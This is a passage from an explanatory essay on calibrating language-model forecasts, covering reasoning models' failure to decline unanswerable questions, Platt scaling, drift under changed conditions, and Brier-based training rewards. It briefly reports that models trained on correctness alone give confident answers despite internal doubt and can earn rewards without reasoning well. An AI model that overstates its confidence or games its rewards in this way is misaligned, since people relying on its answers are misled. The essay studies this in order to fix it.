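| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, built from Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop of 24%, which matches the 20- and 28-point drops in the table. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was an exception, as it had 80% accuracy and declined 66%. A small language model classified whether each reply counted as declining, and it agreed with people 88% of the time. That error rate makes differences of a few points unreliable, but it can't easily explain drops this large.

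The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that such models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Training that rewards only right answers could produce this behavior, because a guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't know" never does.

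A written instruction to decline unanswerable questions helped both kinds of models without making them refuse many more answerable ones. But declining is of limited use in forecasting, where nobody knows the answer yet and a model could reply "I don't know" to every question. A forecasting model needs to lower its probability by the right amount instead.

### Correcting confidence with past results

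Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities using its own record, without changing the model. Platt scaling, the method that Metaculus applied to its bots, has four steps. The researcher collects forecasts on questions that have resolved. Each probability *p* then becomes log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are zero at 50% and grow without limit as the probability approaches 100%. The researcher fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, so that the corrected probabilities *p′* match the outcomes as closely as possible:

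$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Finally, the same formula corrects later forecasts. If *b* is zero, an *a* below 1 moves forecasts towards 50% and an *a* above 1 moves them away from it. With *a* = 0.5, 90% becomes 75% and 80% becomes 67%.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, used Platt scaling to make forecasts more extreme. Their system, from the investment firm Bridgewater, runs ten agents that separately search the news and each produce a forecast. A supervising model looks for disagreements between the agents and runs further searches to settle them. If it is highly confident in its revised forecast, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. Finally, Platt scaling with *a* = √3 and *b* = 0 turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 90% into 98%.

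Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge too much, for example by giving 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%. They suspect post-training on human feedback is the cause. Averaging ten forecasts also pulls the result towards the middle. The superforecasters' median forecasts on the same questions needed almost the same stretching away from 50%, with a best value of *a* = 1.72.

The same correction would make an overconfident model more overconfident. If a model is 80% confident and right 65% of the time, as some were in Nel's KalshiBench, raising its confidence to 92% increases its overconfidence from 15 points to 27. The correction also doesn't depend on how much evidence the system found. Without search, the system did much worse on live markets than it would have by always answering 50%. Moving poorly informed forecasts further from 50% may have contributed to this.

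### What happens to the correction when conditions change?

Alur and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to other questions by comparing corrections fitted on the same set of 498 questions with corrections fitted on a different set. Without any correction, the Brier score was 0.1140.

| Method | Fitted on the same set | Fitted on a different set | Share of the gain that remains |
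|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 | about half |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 | about a seventh |
| Linear regression | 0.1119 | 0.1125 | about 70% |

Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never slopes downward, so it can fit patterns in one set of questions that don't appear in another, and it lost most of its benefit. The fixed value of √3, which came from earlier research, scored 0.1076, better than any correction from the other set. All of these differences are small, but both sets contain fairly ordinary questions, so the corrections could do worse in a crisis.

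Suppose a model's 90% answers are right 75% of the time, and a fixed correction turns 90% into 75%. The corrected confidence is accurate while accuracy stays at 75%. If a new situation lowers accuracy to 50%, the correction can't adjust, so the forecasts are overconfident by 25 points. They would be overconfident by 40 points without it, so the correction still reduces the Brier penalty for misplaced confidence from 0.16 to about 0.06.

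The researcher could refit it once enough questions had resolved. A drop in accuracy from 75% to 50% would be distinguishable from chance after roughly 16 answers at that level of confidence. But if the questions take three months to resolve, the forecasts stay overconfident for at least that long, which may be most of the crisis.

Even in stable times, a single correction treats familiar and new questions alike. Suppose the 75% average combines 80% accuracy on familiar questions, which make up five-sixths of the total, with 50% accuracy on new ones. Assigning 75% confidence to every answer makes the model slightly underconfident on the familiar questions and badly overconfident on the new ones. Platt scaling with a positive *a* also keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve AUROC.

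Soru and Marshall found a similar problem across topics in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025). Their system generated 150 forecasts in February 2024 and checked them in October. They discarded the invalid forecasts, fitted a correction curve on half of the rest and tested it on the other 72. The system scored 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone, but its probabilities were too low on climate change and too high on energy. A single curve can't correct both errors, because it adjusts every 60% forecast the same way regardless of topic.

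The test set had only about five forecasts per topic, so these two errors may be due to chance. The system also searched for trends and news, so the curve alone may not explain its better score. Because both halves of the forecasts covered the same months, the test provides little evidence about a change in conditions.

Adding a measure of novelty to the formula would let the correction treat cases differently:

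$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b - c\,n$$

Here *n* is 1 for a new case and 0 for a familiar one, and *c* sets how much to lower confidence on new cases. In the example above, this formula could correctly give 80% to the familiar questions and 50% to the new one. *n* could come from the date, the "unknown" feature for names, or the spread of answers. None of these studies tests such a correction.

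If a detector caught only half of the new cases in the example, the right corrected confidence for everything else would be about 77%, because fewer new cases would remain to lower the average. The model would then be 27 points overconfident on the missed cases, slightly more than with no detector. The Gemma models' "unknown" feature missed about half of the new songs. Checking a question's date would catch everything after the cutoff but miss relevance shifts.

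### Training for calibrated forecasts

Developers can reward a model for calibration during training instead of correcting its forecasts afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer and gives nothing for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence. Sarfati and colleagues explain that this can make calibration worse even as accuracy improves. They describe a method called RLCR that adds a Brier score to the reward.

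The prompts in OpenForesight, the dataset they used, describe a reward of this kind. A right answer at confidence *p* earns −(1 − *p*)² and a wrong one earns −1 − *p*². If the answer has a chance *a* of being right, the average reward is

$$-a(1-p)^2 - (1-a)(1+p^2) = (a^2 - 1) - (p-a)^2$$

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. A model whose true chance is 60% scores −0.64 on average if it states 60% confidence and −0.73 if it states 90%. The other term rewards better answers. Without it, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

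EF-8B was trained on questions from this dataset and was still overconfident by about 13 points on similar questions. Sarfati and colleagues describe its training only as a form of reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so its overconfidence isn't necessarily evidence against Brier rewards. In work by Xuan and colleagues, rewarding calibration sharply reduced the overconfidence of models that search.

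Mathematics is a harder test of whether calibration training carries over. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, a method that rewards reasoning and stated confidence separately so that the two goals don't interfere. They tested the model four times on each of 145 competition problems from outside the probes' training set. Even after a further correction, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125. A probe had a slightly higher ECE, 0.143, but ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.87 for the best alternative. So confidence estimates can separate right answers from wrong ones quite well on unfamiliar problems and still be off by more than 10 points on average.

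Forecasting is harder to train than mathematics. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that outcomes are noisy, because a good 70% forecast looks wrong three times in ten. A model can also earn rewards on yes-or-no questions without reasoning well. And most past questions are unsuitable because the model already knows the answers. Training on those could teach it to answer with high confidence, which would be a mistake for events after its cutoff. To obtain more training questions, they propose using past events that the model recalls poorly and invented alternatives to real events.

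A calibration reward can teach a model to be less confident in new situations only if the training includes such situations and the model can recognize them. Questions from a few calm years would mostly teach it how often forecasts come true in calm years. Developers could test whether the model has learned to adjust its confidence by leaving questions about one kind of upheaval, such as bank failures, out of the training, then comparing its overconfidence on those questions with its overconfidence on ordinary ones.
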